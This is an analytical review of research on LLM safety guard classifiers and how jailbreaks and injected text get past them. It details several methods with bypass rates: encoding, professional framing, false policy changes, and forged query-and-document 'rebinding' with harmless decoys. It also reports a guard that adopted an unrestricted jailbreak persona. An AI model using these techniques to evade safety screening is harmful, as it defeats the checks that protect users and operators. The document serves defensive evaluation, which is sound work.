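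Llama Guard 4 may have decoded the Base64, or it may have learned that encoded text is usually harmful. Testing it on encoded harmless requests would distinguish the two, since a guard that decodes them should clear them. Chang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 flagged only 0.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but they describe these prompts as ordinary instructions and role-play variants and don't mention encoding.

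*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry group MLCommons, compared how a range of chat models responded to attack prompts and to plain versions of the same requests. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but lowered it for three models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Perhaps these models recognise the jailbreak and refuse requests that they would have answered if asked plainly. For gpt-oss-120b, the model that OpenAI's larger guard is based on, the rate rose by only 3.3 percentage points.

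### Young's test of ten guards

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the broadest comparison of guards on jailbreaks. Young gave ten open guards 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, once each, and scored a guard as correct if it flagged a harmful prompt or cleared a harmless one. Most of the prompts came from public collections, including jailbreaks that circulated online in 2022 and 2023. Another 145 were new and mostly presented a request as academic research, corporate security work or a personal emergency.

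Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that the ability to generalise should matter more than overall accuracy when choosing a guard.

The drop is hard to interpret because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. The accuracy figures fit a public set of 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and a new set of 135 harmful and 10 harmless. These counts total 1,445, although the rows in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545. With these counts, a guard that labeled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points, without detecting a harmful prompt in either.

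The last two columns below are estimates that remove this effect, assuming each guard was right about harmless prompts equally often in both sets. Young does not give public and new scores for the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts flagged (estimate) | Harmful new prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
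| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

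When only the attacks are counted, Llama Guard 3 8B's drop of 26 points shrinks to about 3. The model did nearly as badly on the public attacks as on the new ones, and its score on the public set came mostly from correctly marking harmless conversations as safe. Qwen3Guard's drop grows slightly.

### An attack effect or a familiar benchmark?

Young never shows a guard the same request with and without a disguise, so the test yields no bypass rate. The test also doesn't compare plain requests with attacks, because around 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts are already jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard caught most of those jailbreaks but failed on a different kind of disguise, which uses a plausible professional reason and no persona or override.

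Pooled across categories of plain requests from JailbreakBench, the ten guards wrongly cleared between 7.8% and 24.4%, depending on the category. They cleared about 45% of the older jailbreaks and 87.3% of the new business-framed requests, which suggests that disguise helps requests get through. The underlying requests differ between these groups, so some of the increase may not be due to disguise.

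Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public prompts but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The guards may have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing those particular prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the public requests into the new framings and the new requests into the old templates. If Qwen3Guard had memorised the templates, it would catch the new requests in old templates and miss the public requests in new framings.

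The labels are a bigger problem. The new prompts include a question about which household chemicals never to mix and an apprentice locksmith's question about how lockpicking works. Another asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family. Young counts a guard as wrong if it clears prompts like the first two, which Young calls boundary cases, and counted about 88% of the guards' answers in that category as wrong. Many moderators would clear those prompts too. The annotators agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that shows only that they applied the same standard.

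A guard's own taxonomy may not cover these prompts either. Pleading for a refund doesn't fall under any category in a typical list of harms, so a fixed-taxonomy guard that allows it is working as designed. A policy-conditioned guard could flag the same message if the shop supplied its returns policy. If a prompt is labeled "refuse" but no policy is attached, there is no definite right answer for such a guard.

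The new set is also small. Young gives it a margin of error of 8.2 points, which is larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's entire drop. Several categories contain only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves a guard's score in that category by ten points. Young also wrote the new prompts to test styles expected to succeed. These limitations don't fully explain a fall as large as Qwen3Guard's, but they make the exact size of that fall and the ranking of the guards on new prompts unreliable.

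### Guards that answer the request

Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which Young calls "helpful mode". NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, the Granite model wrote one. When given a jailbreak meant to make a chat model adopt an unrestricted persona, the Nemotron model adopted the persona and wrote that no rules applied to it.

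Young's explanation is that both guards started as general-purpose assistants and that their safety training didn't fully replace the old behaviour. This is plausible but untested. The test set-up may also have contributed, because 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs couldn't be read as verdicts when Young tried different prompt formats.

Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful content. That would be true if the application showed the guard's output to the user, but most applications only check the output for a verdict. The more likely danger is that the application finds no verdict and lets the request through. The rates also overstate how often the guards wrote something harmful. Some of Young's examples are harmless, such as a guard acting as a shop assistant for a customer who claims special status. Young found the cases by searching automatically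 for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand.

Missing verdicts also make it harder to conclude that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised best. Young reports that it correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and, elsewhere, that it allowed only 12.5% of them. If both figures are right, it gave no usable verdict on the other 38% or so. Its steady score across the two sets could then reflect how it formatted its answers as much as how well it judged the prompts.

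Young tested neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor Shieldstral. Shieldstral can't answer a prompt instead of classifying it, because its software reads only the scores for "yes" and "no", though a jailbreak could still distort those scores. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning and verdict, so it could answer the prompt instead. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for chat use are more relevant to this failure than to ordinary misclassification.

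### Screening the reply as well as the prompt

In *Cognitive Overload Attack*, Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) jailbroke GPT-4 and other chat models by hiding a disguised request among demanding side tasks. Such attacks suggest a reason to check replies, because a guard on the input has to pick out the request from the side tasks, while the chat model has already done so by the time it answers. For the attack to succeed, the reply must contain the harmful material in some form. But an attacker can ask for a disguised answer, and a reply can look innocent without the question that prompted it.

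In later tests, the second check added less than this reasoning suggests. Chang and colleagues ran jailbreaks on ChatGLM3-6B, an old chat model with weak protections, and kept the ones that an automated grader judged to have worked. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these at the input. It then flagged 13.7% of the replies to the prompts it had missed, which raised the total caught from 59.2% to 64.8%. OpenAI's moderation service missed 56.2% of the prompts and caught only 3.1% of those at the output. These output rates cover only attacks that the same guard had already missed at the input, so they probably understate how well it would do on replies in general, but they are the relevant rates for an operator deciding whether to run the same guard twice.

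*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on replies from four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Llama Guard 4 missed 65.8% of the harmful replies. Its miss rate was highest, at 74.8%, when the attacker built up to the request over several turns, but it was still 61.8% when the attacker simply asked once, so most of the misses have little to do with the attack.

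Jeon and colleagues state that the labels in this test came from the prompts and that nobody labeled the replies. That is hard to reconcile with their results, which imply that only about 4.5% of replies counted as harmful, because the harmful half of JailbreakBench alone makes up 7% of the source prompts. If some labels did come from the prompts, the test would have counted a miss when a guard correctly cleared a polite refusal to a harmful prompt. The same guard missed only 21% on another set of replies, which people had labeled, so its true miss rate depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply.

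Checking both the input and the output does not stop a persistent attacker either. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that one automated jailbreak method still succeeded more than half the time against a chat model with OpenAI's classifier on both. The method was as successful against Llama Guard 3, which judged the prompt and reply together.

Output screening works much better when the exact text to block is known in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched replies for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. The filter only compares strings, so misleading text can't sway it, but it also can't recognise harmful advice, which has no fixed wording. Input screening can also fail on long prompts, because a guard may inspect less of the text than the chat model receives, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues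 showed in *Prompt Overflow* (2026).

### The untested case: a jailbroken input and a supplied policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing transferred jailbreaks on a policy-conditioned guard. Three annotators used a safety policy from MLCommons to hand-label replies that nine attack methods had drawn from chat models. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard received a system prompt written to match that policy.

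| Guard | Harmful replies flagged | Acceptable replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 6.9% |
| WildGuard | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.8% | 16.6% |

Reading a policy in context didn't make gpt-oss-safeguard worse than the fixed-taxonomy guards here. It caught slightly less than WildGuard but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that it had an advantage because its instructions matched the standard used for the labels. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labeled for toxicity and jailbreak attempts, its F1 score was only 32%, compared with 49% for Llama Guard 4. The mismatch between its policy and ToxicChat's labels may partly explain its low score.

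This still tests the guard on replies, which may not retain much of the disguise used in the prompt. The results also include no plain versions for comparison, so a bypass rate can't be calculated. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read their policy in context, covers other skills, such as understanding single rules, working out how rules depend on each other and adapting to an unfamiliar framework.

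No known 2026 test gives a policy-conditioned guard the same harmful requests in plain and jailbroken form while holding the policy fixed, so the rates at which transferred jailbreaks bypass gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are unknown. Those rates could depend on the policy. A guard that answers a general question about safety can flag a prompt because the jailbreak itself looks suspicious. But if Shieldstral's query is about physical violence, a strange persona or a block of Base64 is not a violation. The guard has to detect the violent content in the disguised request, unless the developer adds a second query about attempts to get around safeguards.

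## Experiments on injected text that changes the policy or the question

An attacker who injects text leaves the harmful request undisguised and tries to change either the guard's rules or what it judges. A false "safe" verdict may therefore mean that the guard applied the wrong rules or that it judged the wrong text.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and gets the message past the guard by adding a paragraph. The paragraph may have claimed that the platform allows questions about burglary, and the guard may have reached its verdict as if that were true. This is persuasion, in the loose sense that a claim in the content has the same effect as a statement by the developer. Alternatively, the paragraph may have contained a forged task with a harmless remark in it, and the guard may have graded that remark instead of the burglary question, which is called target rebinding.

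The two explanations need different fixes. A guard trained not to accept claims about its rules could still grade the wrong text, because rebinding doesn't require such a claim. Even if the guard always correctly identified where the content began and ended, it could still act on a false exception written inside it.

The two explanations also predict different results. If the injected text persuades the guard, a bare claim or order should succeed without a second document. If the guard is grading a planted document, a bare order should fail, the forged task should need to be fairly complete, and the verdict should depend on how harmful the planted document is.

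### False rule changes in Poly-Guard

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, included a false change of rules among their attacks. Their benchmark takes more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 real policy documents in eight areas, such as finance, law and social media. Language models wrote examples that break each rule, along with closely related examples that don't. For the attack portion, Kang and colleagues appended text to harmful items, starting from three strategies:

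- Risk category shifting announces a new list of harms that doesn't cover the item. This is policy redefinition.
- Reasoning distraction gives the guard an unrelated problem to solve.
- Instruction hijacking tells the guard what to answer.

Starting from these, an automated process with GPT-4o as the optimiser repeatedly rewrote the added text using feedback from the guard, which makes the attacks adaptive.

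Kang and colleagues attacked the five guards they considered most advanced, using only items that all five flagged without an attack. Their attack success rate is therefore the rate at which attacks got these items past the guards.

| Guard | Average bypass rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
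| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (GDPR) |
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (GDPR) |

The attacks had a low success rate against WildGuard partly because it readily flags even harmless text, which makes it hard to push toward a "safe" verdict. On items about GDPR, the EU's data protection law, WildGuard flagged 81% of the harmless examples, while Granite Guardian 5B flagged 17%. On the same items, the attacks got past WildGuard 36% of the time and past the Granite model 97% of the time.

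Over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, though. In finance, WildGuard had an F1 score of 86.5% and a recall of 77.1%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, those figures imply that it flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones, yet its bypass rate was 3.6%. WildGuard seems more robust than the others in finance.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that guards resist attacks better on serious risks. They compared practices that the EU AI Act prohibits with ones it regulates less strictly, and WildGuard's bypass rate was close to zero on the eight prohibited categories. But WildGuard also flagged about 92% of the harmless examples in those categories, and about 75% in the other 19, so its low bypass rate on serious risks may be mostly due to over-refusal.

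These results show that appended text can defeat most of the guards, but not why. The published rates by guard and area combine the three strategies. Even separate rates would be hard to interpret, because the optimiser could move away from the strategy it started with. For example, text that began as a false list of categories might have ended up working as a distraction. The results also include no comparison with neutral text, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed regardless of what the added text meant.

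The benchmark is also a less direct test of policy-conditioned guards than its name suggests. The examples and their labels were based on policy documents, but Kang and colleagues ran the guards in their default configurations. The attack text therefore competed with each guard's usual rules, not with a policy supplied by a developer.

### Taking a forged task apart

Kanwat designed an experiment on Shieldstral to separate the two explanations, and fixed the predictions and protocol before running it. The experiment used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, that none of the earlier exploratory runs had used. With no attack, Shieldstral scored 75 of them above 0.9, and only these counted. The attack added text but left the wording of each request unchanged, so it could not work by disguising the request. It succeeded if the added text brought the score below 0.5.

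Kanwat forged Shieldstral's instruction, query and document fields, separately and together, inside the document field that the attacker controls. In the full attack, the forged query repeated the guard's real safety question and the forged document was harmless. Any order in the added text was the same sentence telling the guard to disregard the section above.

| Text added after the request | Bypass rate |
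|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Neutral filler of similar length | 0% |
| The order alone | 0% |
| The order, presented as a note | 0% |
| The order in a forged instruction field | 0% |
| Forged instruction and query | 0% |
| Forged document | 9% |
| Forged query and document | 100% |
| Forged instruction, query and document | 92% |

With 75 requests, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, and an observed rate of 100% with a true rate as low as 95%. The gap between the rows is far too large to be due to chance.

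The forged query and document also changed the verdict by a wide margin, lowering the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. The logit for "yes" went from about 4.3 above the logit for "no" to about 4.1 below it. No attacked request scored above 0.469. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have caused many more false alarms and still missed 84% of the attacked requests.

According to Kanwat, the attack works because the guard grades the last complete task in its input. The attack adds a second query and document to the prompt, and because all the labels are plain text, nothing marks the first pair as the real one. A forged query or a forged document alone doesn't make a complete second task.

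The order did not help the attack, though it should have if the guard had been obeying the attacker. Adding it to the forged query and document lowered the bypass rate from 100% to 92%, so six requests no longer got through. This comparison is a weak test because the rate could not rise above 100%, but the order also failed in each of the four conditions without a forged document.

The 100% figure comes from one forged query and one harmless document, both chosen in advance and used on blunt requests that the guard had confidently flagged. Kanwat's benchmark of five guards drew on 300 items from six sources, counted every item scoring at least 0.5, and varied the planted text. In that benchmark, the same combination of forged query and document got past Shieldstral 71% of the time, while a forged document alone did so 25% to 37% of the time. The query is therefore less essential than the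 table suggests, though it still roughly doubles the rate.

### The planted document and the verdict

Kanwat calls the planted document a decoy. If the guard is grading the decoy, a harmful decoy should make the attack fail, even with the rest of the forged text unchanged. A guard that was only following instructions in the forged text would answer "safe" whatever the decoy contained.

Kanwat compared three decoys on 39 requests, after first giving each decoy to the guard on its own:

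- A benign decoy scored 0.00 on its own and cleared 100% of the requests.
- A borderline decoy scored 0.03 and cleared 33%.
- A harmful decoy scored about 1.0 and cleared none.

The harmful decoy rules out simple obedience, but it doesn't establish rebinding by itself, because any guard that read the whole message would flag a message containing two harmful texts. The benign decoy is more informative, since a guard that read the whole message would still have flagged the original request. In these cases the verdict depended heavily on the decoy and hardly at all on the request.

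With the borderline decoy, the median score was 0.71. If Shieldstral had graded only the decoy, the score should have stayed near 0.03, so the original request was evidently still affecting it. "Grades the last document" is therefore an approximation. More accurately, the guard gives most of the weight to the last document, but the request matters again when the decoy is at all doubtful.

A larger test used 40 decoys, ranging in score from 0.00 to 1.00, on 150 flagged requests. Decoys that scored below 0.1 cleared 98% of the requests and decoys above 0.9 cleared none. Spearman's rank correlation between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84. (This measure compares only the order of the two lists, and −1 would mean that every more harmful decoy had a lower bypass rate.)

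Kanwat predicted a correlation of −0.8 or stronger, and a bypass rate that never rose from one band of decoy scores to the next. The estimated correlation meets the first condition, but its 95% interval runs from −0.93 to −0.67, and a separate set of development data gave −0.78. The second condition failed because of some decoys in the middle of the range. Kanwat describes the prediction as partly supported, which seems fair.

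A decoy's own score is also an imperfect guide to how well it will work. The borderline decoy in the smaller test scored 0.03 but cleared only a third of the requests, while decoys with scores in that range cleared 98% on average in the larger test. Perhaps a decoy on a sensitive topic looks harmless alone but suspicious beside a harmful request. This explanation is a guess, because the two tests used different requests and different rules for what counted as flagged.

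The smaller test exists because of a mistake. Kanwat had planned to include a harmful decoy in the pre-registered experiment, but the one chosen scored only 0.03 by itself. This was the borderline decoy, which cleared 29% to 35% of the requests, and Kanwat reports that the planned comparison was not a valid test. The comparison with a truly harmful decoy came later and is exploratory, so the sequence of 100%, 33% and 0% carries less weight than the ablation. The test with 40 decoys makes up for some of this, since Kanwat registered its prediction in advance under a second protocol.

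### A different document, not a different question

Kanwat's results suggest that the attack works through the forged document rather than by replacing the guard's question. In five exploratory variants on 45 requests, the forged query asked about something irrelevant, such as whether the text was a poem or a weather forecast, and the forged document repeated the harmful request. A guard that answered the new question would say "no" and clear the request, but these variants cleared only 0% to 9%.

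Shieldstral therefore seems to still assess safety, but of different text. The forged query is needed mainly to make the planted text look like a task. This is mildly reassuring about the policy-sensitivity claim, because Shieldstral's training made it depend heavily on its query, yet the attacker's query did not replace the original one.

However, questions about poems are a poor substitute for the questions Shieldstral was trained on. It was trained to answer "no" when a harmful text doesn't match the category in the query. An attacker could try to exploit this by leaving a harmful request in place, such as one about violence, and supplying a question about a different category of harm. Kanwat's reported examples don't include this combination, although Shieldstral's training makes it the most plausible version of policy redefinition.

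Kanwat also examined the model's internals with activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some of the internal activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If copying the activations at a certain word changes the answer, those activations probably contained relevant information. Kanwat used 100 pairs of inputs, each consisting of an attacked prompt and the same prompt with the request and the decoy swapped.

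Copying the activations at the final position reversed at least 99% of the verdicts from layer 20 onward in the 26-layer model. This had to happen at some point in the later layers, because the guard produces its answer at that position. Copying the activations at the forged labels, with or without the forged query between them, reversed at most 3%. This is weak evidence against rebinding, because those positions held identical text in both runs and Kanwat didn't patch the request or the decoy. Kanwat treats the experiment as uninformative. The evidence for rebinding therefore comes from the guard's behaviour, and nobody has identified a mechanism inside the model that carries it out.

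### Position and labels

When Kanwat moved the forged query and document in front of the request, the bypass rate fell from 100% to 15%, so position matters a great deal. But neutral filler at the end produced no bypasses, so the attack can't be explained only by Shieldstral giving most weight to whatever comes last.

Rebinding explains the drop fairly well. When the forged task comes first, the real request follows the decoy with no new label between them, so the guard reads the request as part of the same document and grades both. The remaining 15% is harder to explain. Kanwat later found that a search guided by the guard's score often succeeded with forged text at the front, which suggests that the fixed attack understates how well attacks from that position can work.

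The exact form of the labels made little difference. Seven styles gave bypass rates between 83% and 100%, while the same words with no labels cleared none of the requests, so a filter for one particular label would miss most of the alternatives. The result also fits the idea that the guard responds to the general shape of a task, since the other styles should have failed if it had learned to recognise only the literal labels from its training.

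### Policy wording and secrecy

Across eight phrasings of the policy, each attacked with a matching forged query, the median bypass rate was 99% and the range was 87% to 100%. Kanwat had registered a prediction that wording would matter a lot, which turned out to be wrong. The results suggest that a developer couldn't stop the attack by rewording the policy.

Without an attack, the phrasing did change how well the guard worked, and the number of requests it flagged ranged from 45 to 98. A forged task would remove nearly all of the best policy's advantage over the worst, though a developer who compared the two on ordinary harmful requests might reasonably expect the best one to be safer.

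In those eight tests the attacker had the right question every time. A developer might hope to prevent this by keeping the policy private, and Kanwat tested that too, in exploratory runs that kept the decoy benign and changed the forged query:

| Forged query | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases and variants on related topics | up to 100% |
| A generic safety question | 89% |
| An unrelated question | 9% |
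| Five guesses at once, none of them the real query | 100% |

The attacker's text has to look like a safety question, but the attacker doesn't need to know the developer's question. Keeping that question secret would help if the guard compared it with the injected one and followed the original, but Shieldstral apparently doesn't do this.

This removes most of the protection that a private policy might offer against forged tasks. The attacker must still know that the guard expects a query and a document, but Mistral's documentation describes the format. The tests with different labels suggest that an approximate copy of it is enough. Kanwat didn't test whether hiding the policy helps against policy redefinition.

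Kanwat's requests were plainly dangerous, so an attacker could easily guess that the guard screening them was using a general safety question. Secrecy might help more with a policy such as a bank's rule against discussing competitors, because a generic question about safety might count as unrelated to it. The runs on query knowledge don't show whether it would, and an attacker could still try several guesses in one message.

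### How much room is left for persuasion

Rebinding explains the specific attack that Kanwat studied much better than persuasion does. A complete forged task produced almost all of the effect, while an order by itself produced none. The result also depended on the decoy, which a guard obeying an order would have had no reason to consider.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about false claims in general. It tested an order to disregard some text, not claims that the developer had changed the rules, that a category no longer applied or that an exception covered the request. Even the forged instruction field contained the same order. This was an odd choice for Shieldstral, which was trained to flag less when the instruction field describes a lenient standard. A forged instruction announcing a lenient standard would have directly tested policy redefinition, and it could have given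 a different result.

In a later control on 200 harmful items, Kanwat tested four other kinds of forged text, which claimed that someone had already found the content safe. Examples include a note of approval from a safety team and a record of an earlier verdict. They got 6% to 19% of the items past the guard, compared with 96% for the forged query and document. In Kanwat's benchmark, harmless text without any forged task got past Shieldstral 4.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the items differ, but it suggests that the most effective of these claims had a small effect of its own.

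Claims can work far better on other guards. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared typed decision models, general-purpose language models and purpose-built guards under the same attacks, with 100 items in each condition. One statement, presumably describing the email as a training example, made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged, the highest success rate in the study. The same statement made Meta's Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag the emails.

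Rebinding can't easily explain that result because, as Kanwat points out, the forgeries in *Same Attack, Different Judge* imitate verdicts and signs of authority, and none gives the model a new task to grade. But persuasion may not explain all of the 62% either. In Kanwat's benchmark, the smallest Llama Guard 3 let requests through 41% of the time when harmless text with no forged task was appended. Almost any appended text may get requests past some guards in this family.

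The effect also depends on what the guard is judging. The forgeries never worked on the commercial typed model Jev when it was moderating user inputs, but they got 19% to 29% of the phishing emails past it. One possible reason is that a statement about an email's purpose can be relevant to whether it is phishing. A sample prepared for a security course may be harmless even if its text is identical to a real attack, so it is reasonable for a guard to consider such a statement, but not to accept it on the sender's word alone. A guard should give no weight at all to a claim that the policy has changed, because nothing in the content slot can change the developer's rules.

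Kanwat's main experiment also covers only one guard, one collection of English requests and short documents. It measures only whether Shieldstral clears a message. The chat model behind it would also receive the forged text and might refuse the request or answer the decoy, so the bypass rates are an upper limit on the harm that would follow.

The evidence for rebinding on Shieldstral is strong enough to act on. It supports the shared-stream claim, because the attacker only had to imitate the format around the content. It doesn't confirm or refute the policy-sensitivity claim, because Kanwat didn't compare the effect of an exception in the policy with the effect of the same exception in the content slot.

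## The same attacks on policy-reading and fixed-taxonomy guards

Kanwat's main experiment included no fixed-taxonomy guards, so it couldn't show whether policy-conditioned guards are easier to fool. Two studies from October 2026 come close to testing this. Kanwat's benchmark, GuardRebind, uses forged tasks against two policy-conditioned guards and three fixed-taxonomy ones. *Same Attack, Different Judge* gives identical attack text to the typed decision model Jev, five general-purpose language models acting as judges, and two purpose-built classifiers. Jev and the language models receive their questions from the developer at run time, so they can stand in for policy-conditioned guards. Both studies show how much protection a fixed taxonomy gives in practice, though neither isolates the effect of policy conditioning.

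### Five guards and 52 attack families

For GuardRebind, Kanwat sampled 600 harmful and 600 harmless test items per guard from public datasets, or 200 of each for gpt-oss-safeguard, which ran behind a paid service. Kanwat tested 52 attack families, each a different combination of structural choices such as the style of the forged labels and the number, position and language of the forged tasks. For each item, Kanwat ran three versions of every family with different planted sentences and averaged the results.

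Before running the test items, Kanwat also chose one format-specific attack for each guard, an attack that imitates the guard's input format. For Qwen3Guard, Kanwat replaced the first version with a fuller one after trials on separate training items. The last two columns below give bypass rates.

| Guard | Policy | Flagged with no attack | Clean miss rate | Harmless items flagged | Format-specific attack | Strongest of 52 families |
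|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | in context | 300 of 600 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | in context | 113 of 200 | 43.5% | 12.0% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | fixed | 374 of 600 | 37.7% | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | fixed | 168 of 600 | 72.0% | 2.8% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | fixed | 536 of 600 | 10.7% | 27.8% | 81.7% | 93.4% |

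The two policy-conditioned guards have the lowest bypass rates under the format-specific attack, the opposite of what the policy-sensitivity claim predicts. I don't consider the order strong evidence, because the 95% interval for gpt-oss-safeguard (65% to 79%) includes ShieldGemma's rate. ShieldGemma's classification is disputed, but moving it to the other group would not change the pattern.

The total share of harmful items missed under the format-specific attack, calculated from the two rates, is about 84% for gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, 86% for Shieldstral, 93% for ShieldGemma and 100% for Llama Guard 3. With no attack, Qwen3Guard misses 11% of harmful items and gpt-oss-safeguard 44%. A developer comparing the two on ordinary requests would therefore see a large difference, but a forged task almost entirely removes it.

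### Picking the strongest attack afterwards

The last column overstates what an attacker could expect from an attack chosen in advance. Suppose 52 attacks all have a true bypass rate of 70%, and a researcher tries each on 300 items. The measured rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 76%. Kanwat states that the intervals for the strongest families are not adjusted for this effect.

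On Shieldstral, chance can't explain the gap of more than 27 points between the format-specific attack and the strongest family, so some families must really be better. The 99.2% figure is more useful for an attacker who can download the guard and try all 52 families privately, since they could find the strong one before using it, while 71.7% is more useful for an attacker who has to guess because they have a single attempt and no copy of the guard.

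The strongest attack family is also a poor basis for comparing guards, because Kanwat picked it separately for each guard and every rate is so close to 100% that differences could hardly show.

### The same forgery, different failures

Kanwat again made the planted document, or decoy, harmful to test whether all five guards grade it. The first two columns below give the highest bypass rate among several attacks of each kind.

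| Guard | Orders or notes alone | Forged task with a harmful decoy | Families with a bypass rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 7.0% | 13.6% | 36 of 52 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6.2% | 9.4% | 16 of 52 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.9% | 11.1% | 44 of 52 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 20.2% | 84.3% | 25 of 52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.7% | 0% | 8 of 52 |

Llama Guard 3 is the easiest guard to attack with a forged task. A single forged task with a harmless decoy got 84% to 100% of the items it had flagged past it, in every label style and language that Kanwat tried. Part of this is sensitivity to trailing text, because harmless text with no forged task already had a bypass rate of 41%, and the forged task added as many as 59 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's template also tells it to assess only the last user turn, so it is following its instructions fairly literally when it judges a turn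 planted at the end. Rewriting that instruction might help, though Kanwat didn't test it.

Whether the decoy is harmless or harmful makes little difference to ShieldGemma. A forged instruction, query and document bypassed it 83.3% of the time with a harmless decoy and 84.3% with a harmful one. The strongest attack on ShieldGemma put harmless filler before the request and the forged task after it, which raised the bypass rate from 73.6% to 100%. This looks more like general confusion from surrounding text than target rebinding. Orders alone also cleared more than 10% of the items ShieldGemma had flagged, although Kanwat had predicted that they would not exceed that share for any guard.

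Qwen3Guard resisted most of the attack families because their labels didn't look enough like its own task. Forged tasks with generic labels never had a bypass rate above 18.3%. In a small exploratory test, forging only a conversation got 5 of 40 flagged items through, while forging the whole task, including its policy and category list, got all 40 through. The full forgery is about 1,350 characters long, compared with 110 to 210 for the forgeries used on the other guards, so Kanwat also tested harmless filler of the same length. The filler's bypass rate was only 4.7%, which rules out length as the main cause.

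Some policy-reading guards are easier to fool with a forged task than others, and the same is true of fixed-taxonomy guards. Shieldstral, which reads a policy, and Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed taxonomy, both accept many label styles as a new task. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy, mostly respond to close imitations of their own formats. Generic labels got only 2% to 13% of flagged items past gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard's vulnerability here seems to depend more on what it accepts as a complete task than on whether the developer can change its policy.

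### Two smaller checks: the role boundary and Llama Guard 4

One would expect the role boundary in gpt-oss-safeguard to resist forgery best. Before building the benchmark, Kanwat tested the guard on 30 AdvBench requests. The guard flagged all 30, but forging its own turns got all of them through. With so few requests, the attack's true success rate could be as low as 89%.

Further runs on 30 requests suggest that the guard was grading the planted text. A forgery with a harmless decoy and no order had a bypass rate of 93%, compared with 0% for the same forgery with a harmful decoy. A plain claim that the content was safe never worked. An order to return the "safe" answer worked 20% of the time, so this guard is also somewhat vulnerable to direct orders. The role boundary prevents the attacker from altering the developer's policy, but a forged task can still make the guard apply that policy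 to the planted text.

The format-specific rate fell to 71.7% in the benchmark, whose items came from six sources and were less consistently blunt. The 100% in the last column of the first table comes from a family that included an order to disregard the preceding text, so that result could come from rebinding or from obedience to the order.

Some replies from gpt-oss-safeguard also contained several verdicts, one for each block of content it found. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any verdict was "unsafe". Under that rule, two attack families that stacked several forged tasks had bypass rates of 2.9% to 3.5%. An application that read only the last verdict would have let through 87.3% to 90.6% of the items in those families. Kanwat chose the rule after seeing the replies, but it is the least favourable to the attack, and a developer could easily adopt it.

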